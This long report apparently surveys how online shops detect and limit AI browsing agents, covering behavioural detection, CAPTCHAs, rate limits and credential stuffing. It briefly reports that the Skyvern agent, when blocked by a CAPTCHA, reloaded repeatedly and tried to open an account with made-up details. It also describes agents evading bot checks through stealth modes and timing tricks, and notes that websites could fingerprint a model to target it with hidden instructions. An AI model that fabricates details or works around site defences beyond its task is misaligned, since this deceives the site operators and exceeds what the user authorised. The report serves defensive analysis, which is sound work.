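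Only Lugoloobi and colleagues left an agent out of the classifier's training data to test whether the classifier could detect that it was unfamiliar. They measured this on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best reached 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored only 0.38 on one set of shopping tasks, which means the classifier tended to mistake it for a familiar model.

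A shop may not need to identify a new agent by name if it can tell that the visitor isn't a person. Wang and colleagues think that some differences between agents and people, such as the missing mouse path, may also hold for agents they didn't study. That is plausible, since many agents share the same automation software. But the bot detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested missed about a third of agent sessions, so methods that detect one kind of automation evidently don't work reliably on another.

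There is less evidence on how well detection works against agents that imitate people. Wang and colleagues found that current agents don't try to hide, so their near-perfect score is little evidence that detection would work on agents that do. Kang and colleagues argue that copying a person convincingly at every layer would be expensive, but they left testing this to future work. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, random pauses between actions sharply reduced accuracy until the researchers retrained the classifier on sessions with similar pauses. Giving every model the same browsing instructions had a similar effect. On one set of shopping tasks, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining.

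Retraining is a real defence, but it requires labelled examples of the new behaviour. The researchers had them because they had created the pauses themselves. A shop would first have to discover that its detector was missing something. Security companies are better placed to notice because they see many sites. Cequence (2026) describes operators who changed their software's declared name and addresses but still failed its behavioural checks. However, this is a vendor's account, and the operators had mostly changed identifiers rather than the behaviour being checked.

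Identifying an agent's model also creates a risk for customers. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a malicious website could use the same method to choose hidden instructions that work on that model. A shop has less to gain from identifying the model, because it still wouldn't know what the customer asked the agent to do.

### Watching the whole session

Security companies are moving from a single check on arrival towards continuous monitoring. Cloudflare began releasing one such system, Precursor, on 13 July 2026, according to the company's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Precursor adds a script to a website's pages as they pass through Cloudflare's network. The script records pointer movements, the timing of key presses and whether the page is visible, and sends these records to Cloudflare in batches.

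Cloudflare's servers check the records against each other. For example, a visitor should type only when they have selected a text box. The results build up over the session, so a bot can't erase its history by refreshing the page. Cloudflare also uses them to adjust the visitor's bot score, and can reconsider a visitor who has already passed a challenge.

In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters expect longer observation to help distinguish people from automation. A person's hand trembles slightly, often overshoots, and moves in arcs because the wrist pivots. Simple automation moves the cursor in straight lines or mathematically smooth curves. Developers can add random variation, but Elmore and Wolters argue that keeping up a convincing imitation across a whole session is much harder and more expensive. The argument is reasonable, but their announcement includes no detection rate or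 false positive rate to support it.

Lee and Elmore later reported that Precursor made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones (roughly, websites). These figures show how widely Cloudflare had deployed the system, but not how often it was right. They also found that suspicious behaviour often began partway through a session.

Continuous monitoring suits sessions in which a customer browses and then hands the checkout to an agent. Such a session has no single correct label, and a detector that averages over the whole visit could miss the handover. A system that keeps updating its estimate can at least detect the change in clicking. FP-Agent and the study by Kang and colleagues used only sessions run entirely by a person or entirely by an agent.

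The drawback is that a website has to watch all its visitors closely to find a small number of agents. CyberInsider called Precursor a significant expansion of client-side monitoring. Elmore and Wolters say Precursor records the rhythm of typing but not which keys a visitor presses, and that Cloudflare doesn't connect the data to accounts or lasting profiles. These limits reduce the privacy risk, but visitors have to trust Cloudflare to keep to them.

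### The telecom carrier's browser update

Cequence noticed the telecom carrier's undeclared agent by comparing many visitors. Each session looked like it came from a customer with an up-to-date desktop browser, but about 98 percent of the group's traffic had switched to a new browser version within about 48 hours.

Customers' browsers update gradually, partly because people restart their computers at different times. Faking human mouse movements would not have hidden the sudden switch, because the switch did not depend on how any single visitor behaved.

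Cequence must already have grouped the traffic somehow to calculate that 98 percent of it had changed version. The update therefore probably confirmed a suspicion and would have been less useful for picking out individual agents from mixed traffic. The method also depends on a central operator updating the agents' browsers. A local agent usually runs in its user's own browser, so its version changes only when the user's does.

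### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector makes a lot of mistakes when agents are rare. Suppose a website has 1 million sessions, 1 percent of them from agents, and its detector catches 99 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the people. It would flag 9,900 agent sessions and 9,900 human sessions, so half of its flags would be wrong.

| | Sessions | Flagged as agents |
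|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| People | 990,000 | 9,900 |

The detector flags 19,800 of one million sessions, and half of those flags are wrong. It classifies 99 percent of both agent and human sessions correctly, but there are 99 times as many human sessions. To make 90 percent of the flags correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.11 percent.

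Agents may be much rarer than this. Arkose measured a rate of one session in 5,200, which would mean about 192 agents in a million sessions. The same detector would catch about 190 of them and wrongly flag nearly 10,000 people, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be correct. That percentage will rise as agents become more common, even with the same detector.

The near-perfect scores in the research don't rule out a false positive rate of 1 percent. FP-Agent's test data contained only about 109 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of people would have roughly a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in that sample. With the 30 people Kang and colleagues recruited, the chance would be about three in four. To measure a rate as low as 0.1 percent with any confidence, a website would need many thousands of sessions known to come from people.

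The mistakes may also affect a common kind of visitor. Akamai found that the people its model wrongly flagged tended to open a page, click one link and leave. Online shops get many visits like this, including from people comparing prices. Akamai expects better use of timing to correct some of these errors, but one click provides little evidence of whether a visitor is a person.

The harm these errors do depends on how the website uses the flag. Recording 9,900 extra sessions for later analysis does little harm, but blocking them could lose 9,900 visits from people. A flag that is accurate enough for measuring traffic may therefore be far too inaccurate to justify a block.

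### A correct flag doesn't reveal intent

Even if the website could remove every false positive, it still wouldn't know which of the remaining 9,900 sessions, all from agents, to stop. If 77.4 percent were legitimate, as in Arkose's data on named products, blocking all 9,900 would turn away about 7,660 legitimate sessions to stop about 2,240 others. A different mix of agents could make those numbers better or worse.

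More behavioural data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. If a customer uses Comet to buy a kettle and a thief uses Comet to buy one with a stolen card, both sessions contain pasted text and a pointer that jumps from place to place. The fingerprint identifies the software, which is the same in both cases. A check for agents would also miss a thief who types the order by hand, because he is human.

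The telecom carrier dealt with this by judging separately whether traffic was automated and whether it was malicious. Pogorelec reports that Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the undeclared agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and that the traffic continued under monitoring. The agent was checking bills and trade-in offers, as customers do. Blocking it for being automated would have denied that information to the people who had asked for it.

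An agent's actions can also justify stopping part of its visit. Cequence gives the example of an agent that normally checks order status but starts collecting prices and stock levels across the whole catalogue. Its fingerprint may not have changed, but the shop now has a reason to intervene. Lagonsin reports that the security team at one travel company judged nearly one in five Muse requests abnormal and blocked them, while letting the others through. Cequence was launching a product for this purpose at the time, and it didn't say how many of the blocked requests would have caused harm.

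## Testing visitors with CAPTCHAs and other challenges

A shop that can't tell whether a visitor is a bot can set a challenge instead of simply admitting or blocking the visitor. This gives a wrongly flagged customer a way in. Challenges have never kept out every program, but they add a small cost to each attempt. Agents now pass many of these tests, but attackers would probably pay more to use agents than to use existing solving services.

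### What each kind of challenge makes scarce

Puzzles rely on human perception and attention. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 may require a visitor to pick pictures from a grid, and its competitor hCaptcha offers puzzles of varying difficulty.

Invisible risk scores depend on it being hard for a bot to present a browser that looks like a person's. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each session a score between 0 and 1, with a default pass mark of 0.5. Cloudflare's Turnstile also checks the browser in the background, sometimes alongside a checkbox. A bot that starts with an empty browser lacks the consistent traits and history of ordinary use found in a person's everyday browser.

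Proof-of-work calculations make computing time the scarce resource. Anubis, a free program that site owners install themselves, sets them without needing any personal data.

Most sites with challenges no longer rely on puzzles. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) checked the home pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found reCAPTCHA, hCaptcha or Turnstile on 35,786 of them. Of those, 67 percent used reCAPTCHA v3, which doesn't show visitors a puzzle. The true number of sites with challenges must be higher, because many put them only on login and sign-up pages.

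### The market for solved CAPTCHAs

By 2010 attackers could buy solved CAPTCHAs in bulk, as *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes. When a program creating email accounts reached a CAPTCHA, it sent the image to a solving service, which charged $2 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. The service passed the image to a worker, who typed the answer and was paid about half that rate.

The researchers sent CAPTCHAs from popular websites to eight of these services for up to four months. The services charged $1 to $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. All but one got 86 to 89 percent of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Workers' wages had fallen from as much as $10 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs in 2007 to about $0.75, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam.

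Software was less of a threat at the time because websites could change their puzzles faster than programmers could write new solvers. Motoyama and colleagues considered a solver that cost $10,000 to develop and was right 30 percent of the time. It would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers paid $0.50 per 1,000 puzzles solved, and the website would probably have changed the puzzle by then. The owner of one solving service had tried software and called it "a big waste of time".

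That advantage didn't last. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) describes software that solved Google's picture grids about as reliably as paid workers and more than 3.5 times faster than the quickest human service. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) compared five CAPTCHA-solving services, four of which advertised human workers. The fifth, CapSolver, advertised that it used only AI.

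Ousat and colleagues tested seven services on their own websites in 2026. They asked the challenge providers to verify each answer and aimed for 100 completed trials per service on each type of challenge.

| Challenge | Services offering it | Answers accepted | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 | 100% | 49–53 seconds |
| Turnstile | 6 | 100% | 14–17 seconds |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 | 100% | 55 seconds |
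| hCaptcha, hard | 2 | 58–100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 | 0–63% | 18 seconds |

CAPTCHA-solving services charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. Some took less than ten seconds, which suggests they used software, while others took long enough that they may have used people. The services did badly only against reCAPTCHA v3, where their success rate averaged 23 percent. Its risk score depends on the visitor's session, so a worker elsewhere can't supply it as easily as the answer to a picture puzzle.

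### Six agents on ten test sites

Fayolle and colleagues, a team led from the French research institute Inria, ran the most complete test of challenges against agents. They built ten honeysites, websites made to record the bots that visit them. Nine sites each had at least one defence, and one had none. To succeed, a visitor had to fill in a short form and submit it with a code the page had just generated.

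Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the researchers started 1,449 visits. Six agents made 1,079 of them, scrapers and scripted browsers made 330, and people made 40. The agents were OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT agent and Skyvern. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and Crawl4AI is mainly a crawler that uses a language model.

The table counts a tool as having passed if any version of it got through. People passed every defence.

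| Defence | Scrapers, of 3 | Scripted browsers, of 3 | Agents, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Filter on declared names | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Prosopo, an open-source CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Anubis | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Turnstile | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cloudflare's free bot controls | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Prosopo and Anubis | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's bot controls | 0 | 0 | 5 |

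OpenClaw passed every challenge, as did Claude for Chrome when it used the model Sonnet 4.5. Anubis let through every tool with a real browser. It stopped only the scrapers, because they can't run JavaScript, not because the calculation required too much computing power.

Turnstile stopped ChatGPT agent, which signs its requests, by leaving it on a verification page that never finished loading, yet it let through other agents that don't sign theirs. The signature evidently didn't help ChatGPT agent pass, though it may have had nothing to do with the failure.

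Some agents failed because of their model's rules rather than the strength of the defence. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA 20 times, and Fayolle and colleagues counted these refusals as blocks. Ousat and colleagues found that Comet also refused to fill in any of their protected login forms. These refusals give a shop some protection, but that protection depends on the agent's developer, and an attacker can choose a different agent.

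### Stealth modes that attracted attention

Several agents offer a stealth mode meant to make them look less automated, but it often made them look more automated. The ordinary versions of Crawl4AI and Browser Use passed reCAPTCHA v3, but their stealth versions failed. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed only some of the browser's traits, producing combinations that people's browsers rarely have. Browser Use in stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses that Google and Cloudflare already distrusted. However, Crawl4AI's two stealth versions passed Cloudflare's bot controls, while its ordinary version didn't.

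Fayolle and colleagues then tested how well a classifier could identify the tools from their technical traits, without using their behaviour. They trained it on 80 percent of 1,370 visits and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times.

| Evidence | Visits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Network address | 60% |
| Connection fingerprint | 45% |
| Address and connection | 81% |
| Browser traits | 93% |
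| All of these | 99% |

The address and connection together were enough to identify the cloud agents, but not to tell the local agents apart from each other or from people. Browser traits made most of those remaining distinctions possible. For example, agents' browsers differed in which permissions, such as access to notifications, they reported as available. Browser traits seem to have worked better here than in FP-Agent, perhaps partly because the two teams didn't record exactly the same ones.

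The 99 percent figure is weak evidence about false positives, because each test included only about eight human visits. All 40 human visits in the study came from the researchers' two laptops. The classifier had also seen every tool in training. It could recognise all six agents, but the defences on the sites still let most of them in.

### Why the results may not carry over to a real shop

The honeysites were new, nearly empty and run by one team. The local tools connected from university addresses, which have a good reputation. Cloudflare's bot controls even let through cURL, which identified itself by name, because the free version acts only on traffic from known data centres. The study didn't test paid versions, and it used default settings for the two CAPTCHAs. Its main results show whether a tool got through, but not how often.

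The honeysite results for reCAPTCHA v3 in particular may be too favourable to the bots. All three scripted browsers and five of the six agents passed it there. Ousat and colleagues kept their own test sites online for more than eight months, partly to give the scoring system ordinary traffic to learn from. Of the ready-made agents they tested on those sites, only NanoBrowser, an extension that runs in a person's own Chrome, passed consistently. Browser Use did not pass consistently, although it had passed on the honeysites.

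If the second result is closer to what a shop would see, the score measures the browser's history more than who is using it. An agent running in a customer's own browser benefits from that browser's good history, while a cloud agent doing the same errand may fail.

### How models compare with people on puzzles

Agents have improved quickly at solving puzzles. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the best agents solved only about 40 percent of Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent of a different set of puzzles and 62 percent of harder versions of some of them.

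Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaArena*, gave 4,000 puzzles of 20 types to models and to two people. The people solved 94.1 percent and the best commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 69.2 percent. A small open model that the researchers had trained on similar puzzles reached 71.7 percent. The averages hide large differences between puzzles:

| Puzzle | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
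| Moving a slider into place | 99.5% | 43.9% |
| Adding up dice | 83.0% | 22.5% |
| Selecting patches of an image | 73.5% | 12.5% |
| Finding the unusual pictures among six | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Choosing pictures from a grid of nine | 65.5% | 64.0% |

A shop that used the grid of nine would turn away about as many people as bots. The slider looks much better, but only if the shop limits retries, because an early version of the trained model solved 42 percent of sliders on the first attempt and 91 percent within five.

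The gap also closes when someone trains a model on the puzzle. Before training, the small open model in *CaptchaArena* solved 11.4 percent and mostly failed to submit an answer. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that training produced a similar jump in another open model, from 39.3 to 84.2 percent. One model now handles 20 types of puzzle, which weakens the advantage websites had in 2010, when each new puzzle required a new solver.

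Designers can still invent puzzles that models haven't seen. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8 percent of a new set that stopped every agent tested. The agents often looked at the right part of the screen but chose the wrong action, such as pressing the submit button instead of dragging something. In *CaptchaArena*, training fixed a very similar kind of mistake, so the new puzzles may not stay hard for long. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

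A website can also check how a visitor reached the answer, which combines a puzzle with the behavioural detection described earlier. Song and colleagues accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags behind it made sense. On the eight types of puzzle with this check, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88 percent to 23.8 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45 percent. Before using such a check, a shop would need to know how many of its customers would fail it too.

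### When the price still deters an attacker

An attacker has to weigh the cost of getting through against what each success is worth:

cost per pass = price per attempt ÷ share of attempts that pass

If a service charges $3 per 1,000 attempts at reCAPTCHA v3 and 26 percent of them pass, each pass costs about 1.2 cents. The challenge then deters only those who expect to make less than that each time they get in.

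Motoyama and colleagues estimated how many messages a spammer must send from an email account to recover the price of solving the one CAPTCHA needed to open it. They relied on an earlier study's estimate that one spam email for medicines brought in about $0.00001. The table applies their method to later prices. The figure for language models comes from *COGNITION* (2025), which puts the cost of a successful solution at less than 10 cents for puzzles that are easy for models.

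| Way through | Cost per pass | Messages needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest service, 2026 | $0.0001 | 10 |
| Cheapest service, 2010 | $0.001 | 100 |
| Most expensive service, 2026 | $0.005 | 500 |
| Language model, easy puzzle | Up to $0.10 | Up to 10,000 |

The language model may be by far the most expensive option. *COGNITION* found costs 10 to 100 times higher still for six types of hard puzzle. A small model trained to solve CAPTCHAs would probably cost much less to run, but it would have to compete with services that charge half a cent or less. An attacker who only needs solved CAPTCHAs therefore has little reason to use a general-purpose agent. The agent is more useful for other steps, such as navigating an unfamiliar sign-up form.

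Krebs on Security (2012) argued that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day. This is true for attacks with a high return, since a scalper who makes $20 on a ticket could pay for 4,000 solutions at half a cent each. But Motoyama and colleagues point out that even a tiny price rules out the least profitable abuse, and that CAPTCHAs work better alongside other defences. If an email provider closes spam accounts after 50 messages, a CAPTCHA that costs a tenth of a cent to solve makes those accounts unprofitable. The provider can then save more intrusive checks, such as a text message to a phone, for accounts nearing the break-even point.

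Proof of work usually costs even less to pass. Suppose the calculation takes one second and an hour of processor time costs 5 cents. A million page views would then cost a scraper about $14, or 1.4 cents per 1,000. That might matter to someone copying an entire website for very little return. An agent opening 20 pages to buy a kettle would spend far less on the calculations than on running its language model.

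### The cost to customers

Challenges also burden legitimate users, mostly by taking up their time. The kitchen shop has 9,800 legitimate visits a day and 200 abusive ones. If it gave every visitor a puzzle that took 14 seconds, as the text CAPTCHAs did for paid workers in 2010, its customers would spend 38 hours a day on puzzles. The attackers could get all 200 of their visits through for $1, even at the highest 2026 price. Customers would probably be slower than people who solve CAPTCHAs for a living. If they did as well as the two people in *CaptchaArena*, nearly 600 of them would fail the first time. The lost time and failed attempts help explain why sites challenge only suspicious visitors or use invisible scores.

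These tests are often harder for disabled people. Blind visitors can't use a picture puzzle and may have to rely on an audio version. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) found audio versions particularly difficult and reported that they made up nearly 1 percent of all CAPTCHAs delivered. eBay alone served about 14 million CAPTCHAs a week, so at that rate about 140,000 would have been audio. Newer designs may exclude other people, such as those with a tremor, who have difficulty dragging a slider precisely. Success rates from two annotators don't measure how often this happens.

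A CAPTCHA may block a customer who sends an agent. *AgentBay* (2025) found that 36 percent of one agent's attempts at CAPTCHAs failed. If the shop challenged all 490 daily visits from delegated agents and the agents failed at that rate, about 176 visits would be blocked.

An agent stuck on a CAPTCHA can also cause problems for the shop. When Skyvern couldn't pass the Prosopo CAPTCHA, Fayolle and colleagues saw it reload the page repeatedly and try to open an account on Prosopo's own website with made-up details. It is much better for everyone if the agent asks its user for help, as OpenAI advises developers to arrange, but the order then has to wait until the user responds, which may be the next morning if they requested it just before bed.

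## Limiting requests and protecting logins

A visitor who passes the shop's challenge, or pays a solving service a fraction of a cent to pass it, can start trying stolen passwords. The shop's main protection is then a cap on each visitor's attempts, which works only if the shop can tell which attempts come from the same visitor. This is hard because attackers spread their attempts across thousands of IP addresses, and hundreds of customers using the same cloud agent can look like one visitor.

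### The token bucket

Many rate limits use a method called a token bucket. The server keeps a count of tokens for each visitor and takes one away for each request. New tokens arrive at a steady rate, up to a maximum, and the server refuses any request that arrives when there are none left. If the bucket holds *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens an hour, the most requests a visitor can make in *t* hours is:

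requests = b + r × t

A token bucket suits people because they tend to act in bursts. With a bucket of 20 tokens and one new token a second, a customer can open eight kettle pages at once without hitting the limit. A scraper making ten requests a second empties the bucket in just over two seconds, then gets only one page a second.

A login page needs a much tighter limit, such as a bucket that holds five tokens and gains five an hour. A customer who can't remember her password gets five guesses straight away and another every 12 minutes. An attacker with one million stolen username and password pairs and a single address would need nearly 23 years to try them all.

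### Choosing what to count

The same limit barely slows an attacker who has many addresses. With 50,000 home addresses, each making five attempts an hour, the attacker can try the million pairs in four hours, or three if every bucket starts full. Each address stays within its limit and looks like a household where someone keeps mistyping a password.

Attackers can rent these addresses from residential proxy services, which route traffic through home internet connections. Glazier calls such proxies the "workhorse" of the attacks that Cequence sees every day. Verizon warns in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) that attackers are also turning old industrial routers into proxies. Scans for the report in 2025 found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated wireless modems of this sort with management pages open to the internet.

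Cloud agents cause the opposite problem, because a limit on each address can block many customers who share one. Suppose a provider sends all its agents' traffic through one address, and 200 customers' agents each make 30 requests a minute to a shop, or 6,000 in total. If the shop allows 100 requests a minute from each address, the agents use up the allowance in one second, and the shop blocks all 200 customers for the remaining 59 seconds.

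Counting by device fingerprint may not separate those customers either. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that agents on one platform run the same software on the same hardware, which makes it harder to tell honest users from malicious ones.

Limiting login attempts on each account stops an attacker from guessing hundreds of passwords for one customer. It does little against credential stuffing, which tries each account only once (Langlois, 2025, *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing*). A strict limit also lets a stranger lock a customer out by entering wrong passwords. Account limits work better after login, when they can count requests from a customer and all her agents together, whatever IP addresses they use.

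If the agent signs its requests, the shop can also set a limit for the company that operates it. Allowing that company 6,000 requests a minute would let all 200 customers shop. But one malicious subscriber could use the whole allowance to try a million pairs in less than three hours.

### An allowance for each agent user

Ideally, the shop would limit each of the 200 customers separately without needing to know who they are. Cloudflare describes a way to do this with Privacy Pass, a protocol for anonymous single-use tokens. The agent's provider already knows its subscribers, so it can make sure that each one gets, say, 100 tokens an hour. It works as follows:

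1. The user's software generates a random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. A token issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The shop checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used that number before.

The issuer can't recognise the token when the shop receives it, so the issuer can't use it to track the user across websites. The shop could ask for a token only at login, where an honest customer needs one or two. An attacker with a single subscription could then try 100 passwords an hour. Trying a million username and password pairs in 100 hours would take 100 subscriptions, so the provider would also have to stop people from opening accounts in bulk.

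Each Privacy Pass token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic, and a shop that detects an attack can't cancel the tokens a user still holds. Using the same token at two shops would let them link the visits. Newer designs try to fix these problems. One of them, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, lets a user make a fixed number of visits to each site from a single credential.

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), which is still a draft, Rescorla and Barnes propose using those credentials for web agents. The April version explains that a limit on the whole provider isn't enough because a provider may have a huge number of subscribers, only a few of whom visit a given site. The proposal can't support lists of blocked users or audits of what an agent did, because both require knowing who was responsible.

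Apple has run a related system since 2022, and Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) says that system has shown that token-based rate limits work. Mozilla objects that Apple's tokens require the manufacturer to control the user's device. If many sites demanded them, people with other kinds of devices could be shut out.

### How often stolen passwords work

Credential stuffing works because people reuse passwords. Langlois, a data scientist at Verizon, examined passwords that malware had stolen from 14,742 users' devices. For the median user, only 49 percent of the passwords saved for different services were distinct. Because their devices were infected, these users may have been less careful than average.

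Langlois also studied two years of records from companies that provide workplace logins. Credential stuffing made up 19 percent of login attempts on the median day and 44 percent on the worst day. The share at an online shop could be quite different.

Google's figures on how many stolen passwords still work are the most detailed published, but they are old. From March 2016 to March 2017, Thomas, Li and colleagues collected stolen passwords and checked them against the victims' Google accounts (*Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*).

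| How the password was stolen | Victims whose current Google password was exposed | Risk of hijacking, compared with a random user |
|---|---|---|
| Breach at another company | 7% | 10 times |
| Malware that records typing | 12% | About 40 times |
| Fake login page (phishing) | 25% | 400 times |

The 7 percent figure applies only to breached records that match an existing account, so the success rate across all stuffing attempts is lower. Google's *New research* (2017) reports that only 12 percent of the records from breaches contained a Gmail address. One million records would therefore open about 8,400 Google accounts, a success rate of 0.84 percent. A smaller company would lose fewer accounts because most people on the list have never been its customers. If one in 100 had an account at the kitchen shop and 7 percent of those reused their password, the attacker would get into 700 accounts.

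Even when someone enters the correct password, Google asks for more proof if the login comes from an unfamiliar device or location. Phishing victims were much more likely to lose their accounts, partly because 83 percent of the phishing kits collected the victim's location, which helped the attacker's login look like the victim's.

This check may flag customers' agents, because a cloud agent logging in for the first time uses an unfamiliar device in an unfamiliar place, as a hijacker would. The shop can ask the customer to confirm the login, but if it then marks the agent's machine as trusted, it has to make sure that other customers' agents don't share that machine's fingerprint.

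### The attack on 23andMe

In 2023 an attacker used stolen passwords to get into about 14,600 accounts at 23andMe, a genetic testing company. The attack exposed data about some 10 million people, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO fines 23andMe £2.3 million* (2025). That is an average of nearly 700 people per account, because a feature called DNA Relatives let customers see information about people who shared some of their DNA.

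The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports in *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users' genetic data* (2025) that the attack lasted from April to September. On one day in July, the attacker's program logged in to a single free account more than a million times, or about 12 times a second, which the ICO says made the whole platform stop working. Even a very generous rate limit on each account would have caught this warning sign and stopped the repeated logins.

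23andMe had seen credential stuffing in 2019 and 2020, but EM Law (2025) reports that the company only began simulating such attacks after October 2023, when the breach became public. Its logs also didn't record which addresses had downloaded genetic data, so it couldn't tell how many files the attacker had taken. ICO's *23andMe penalty notice* records that the company later made multi-factor authentication mandatory, so customers need a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone.

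### How much of this involves AI

Credential stuffing apparently doesn't involve AI agents much yet. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches, most of them between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers first got in by abusing credentials in 13 percent of cases, down from 22 percent a year earlier. Part of the fall came from a change in Verizon's categories. Under the old ones, the figure would have been 16 percent. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39 percent of breaches. These figures include passwords stolen by phishing or malware, so credential stuffing accounts for only part of them.

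Verizon also worked with Anthropic to study 793 people or groups that Anthropic had caught misusing its models for cyberattacks. Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, and exploiting software flaws made up 32 percent, so credential abuse made up at most 24 percent. The data covers only one company's models, and it counts techniques rather than login attempts.

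As with solving CAPTCHAs, using an agent for credential stuffing would probably cost more than using existing tools. A login form has the same two boxes every time, so a short script can fill it in. If a language model added one cent to each attempt, trying a million username and password pairs would cost an extra $10,000. That is about $14 for each of the 700 accounts at the kitchen shop, and many of those accounts would be worth less.

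AI may do more damage by helping attackers steal passwords. In Google's study, a phished password was over three times as likely to work as one from another company's breach. But Verizon has so far found almost no change in the share of breaches that begin with phishing.

Glazier wrote in June 2026 that agents weren't yet the main way of attacking APIs, but expected this to change. Like Verizon's report, his article predates Muse.

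### An attack under an agent's name

In one week of October 2026, a credential stuffing operation made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace under the name of a popular consumer agent, apparently without using an agent at all. Pogorelec reports that every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error.

It is surprising that none of them succeeded, because if even one pair in 1,000 had been correct, the attackers should have got into about 400 accounts. The marketplace may have rejected the visits before checking the passwords, or the list may have contained hardly any of its customers. Pogorelec doesn't say which errors the marketplace returned.

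A marketplace that exempted this agent by name would have removed one of its defences. Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do instead, and treats visits as abuse when they only reach the sign-in page and always fail to log in. This works for a group of visits, but a single failed login could easily come from a customer who has forgotten her password. The marketplace therefore has to work out which visits belong together, which the attackers made easier here by giving them all the same name.

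### Blocking logins that customers wanted

Deciding what to do is much harder when a customer gives her own password to a program. *When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, 2026) describes a 31-day campaign in which Cequence blocked more than 3.51 million logins at a large consumer platform, including 241,000 on the busiest day. The logins came from an open-source Python library that legitimate users had connected to AI assistants, home automation systems and other tools to retrieve their own data.

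The library sent usernames and passwords to the login system used by the platform's mobile app, without opening a web page. The requests came from thousands of IP addresses, so an ordinary rate limit might have missed them. If they had been spread evenly across 5,000 addresses, each address would have made about 23 login attempts a day, well below the 120 allowed by a limit of five an hour.

Bot scores didn't help much either. About 82 percent of the blocked traffic scored below 50 on Cequence's scale of confidence that a visitor is a bot. A platform that blocked only attempts scoring 50 or more would have let nearly 2.9 million through.

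Cequence recognised most of them because they hadn't set up a normal browser session first and handled cookies differently from people's browsers. This signal accounted for 3.09 million blocks, across only 118 fingerprints.

Many AI agents run browsers, including the one Cequence found on the telecom carrier's sites, although Harrell, Cequence's director of product marketing, concludes that agents "do not run browsers" and that companies should treat them as bots. His description does fit this library, a fixed piece of code that sent the same kind of request whether an AI assistant or a home automation system called it. Harrell doesn't say what share of the logins came from AI assistants, so the 3.51 million can't be used as a count of AI agent traffic.

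Calling the users attackers is also misleading. Harrell argues that "intent does not change the security profile", which is true of the load on the servers. The platform had to pay for millions of automated logins and had good reason to worry about programs collecting health and fitness data. But it matters a great deal to the account holder whether a thief or her own assistant has logged in. In a shorter account, Pogorelec says only that Cequence blocked 3.51 million "unauthorized login attempts", which a reader could easily take to mean credential stuffing.

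The number of people affected was probably far smaller than the number of blocks. Harrell says the library served hundreds of thousands of users. If there were 300,000, each would have averaged about 12 blocked logins that month. Some of those were probably automatic retries after an earlier block.

A platform could separate these logins from credential stuffing by checking how often the passwords are correct. Most stuffing attempts fail, while people who connect their own accounts usually enter the right password. But a platform that blocks requests before checking the password, as good defences often do, never gets this information.

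### Garth and Garmin's customers

Harrell names neither the platform nor the library. The case of Garth, another library, shows what a dispute like this looks like to users, although neither Harrell nor Garth's documentation links it to Cequence's case. Garth gave programs access to Garmin Connect, which stores data from Garmin's fitness watches. According to its documentation, Garth reached more than 350,000 downloads a month, though this isn't a count of users, because one system may download it many times.

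Garth's *Getting Started* instructions have users enter their Garmin email address and password, and a multi-factor code if Garmin requires one. Garmin then changed its login process, and new logins through Garth stopped working. The maintainer didn't have time to adapt the library and ended the project.

Some of Garmin's customers were angry. In *TLS fingerprinting blocks third-party clients*, a thread on Garmin's forum, a software developer says he had wanted to give a language model access to his own fitness records. He accepts that Garmin has to control costs and abuse, and asks for a public API that any customer can use. According to a notice in the thread, Garmin had temporarily stopped taking applications for its developer programme. Another customer replies that the programme had never admitted personal open-source scripts.

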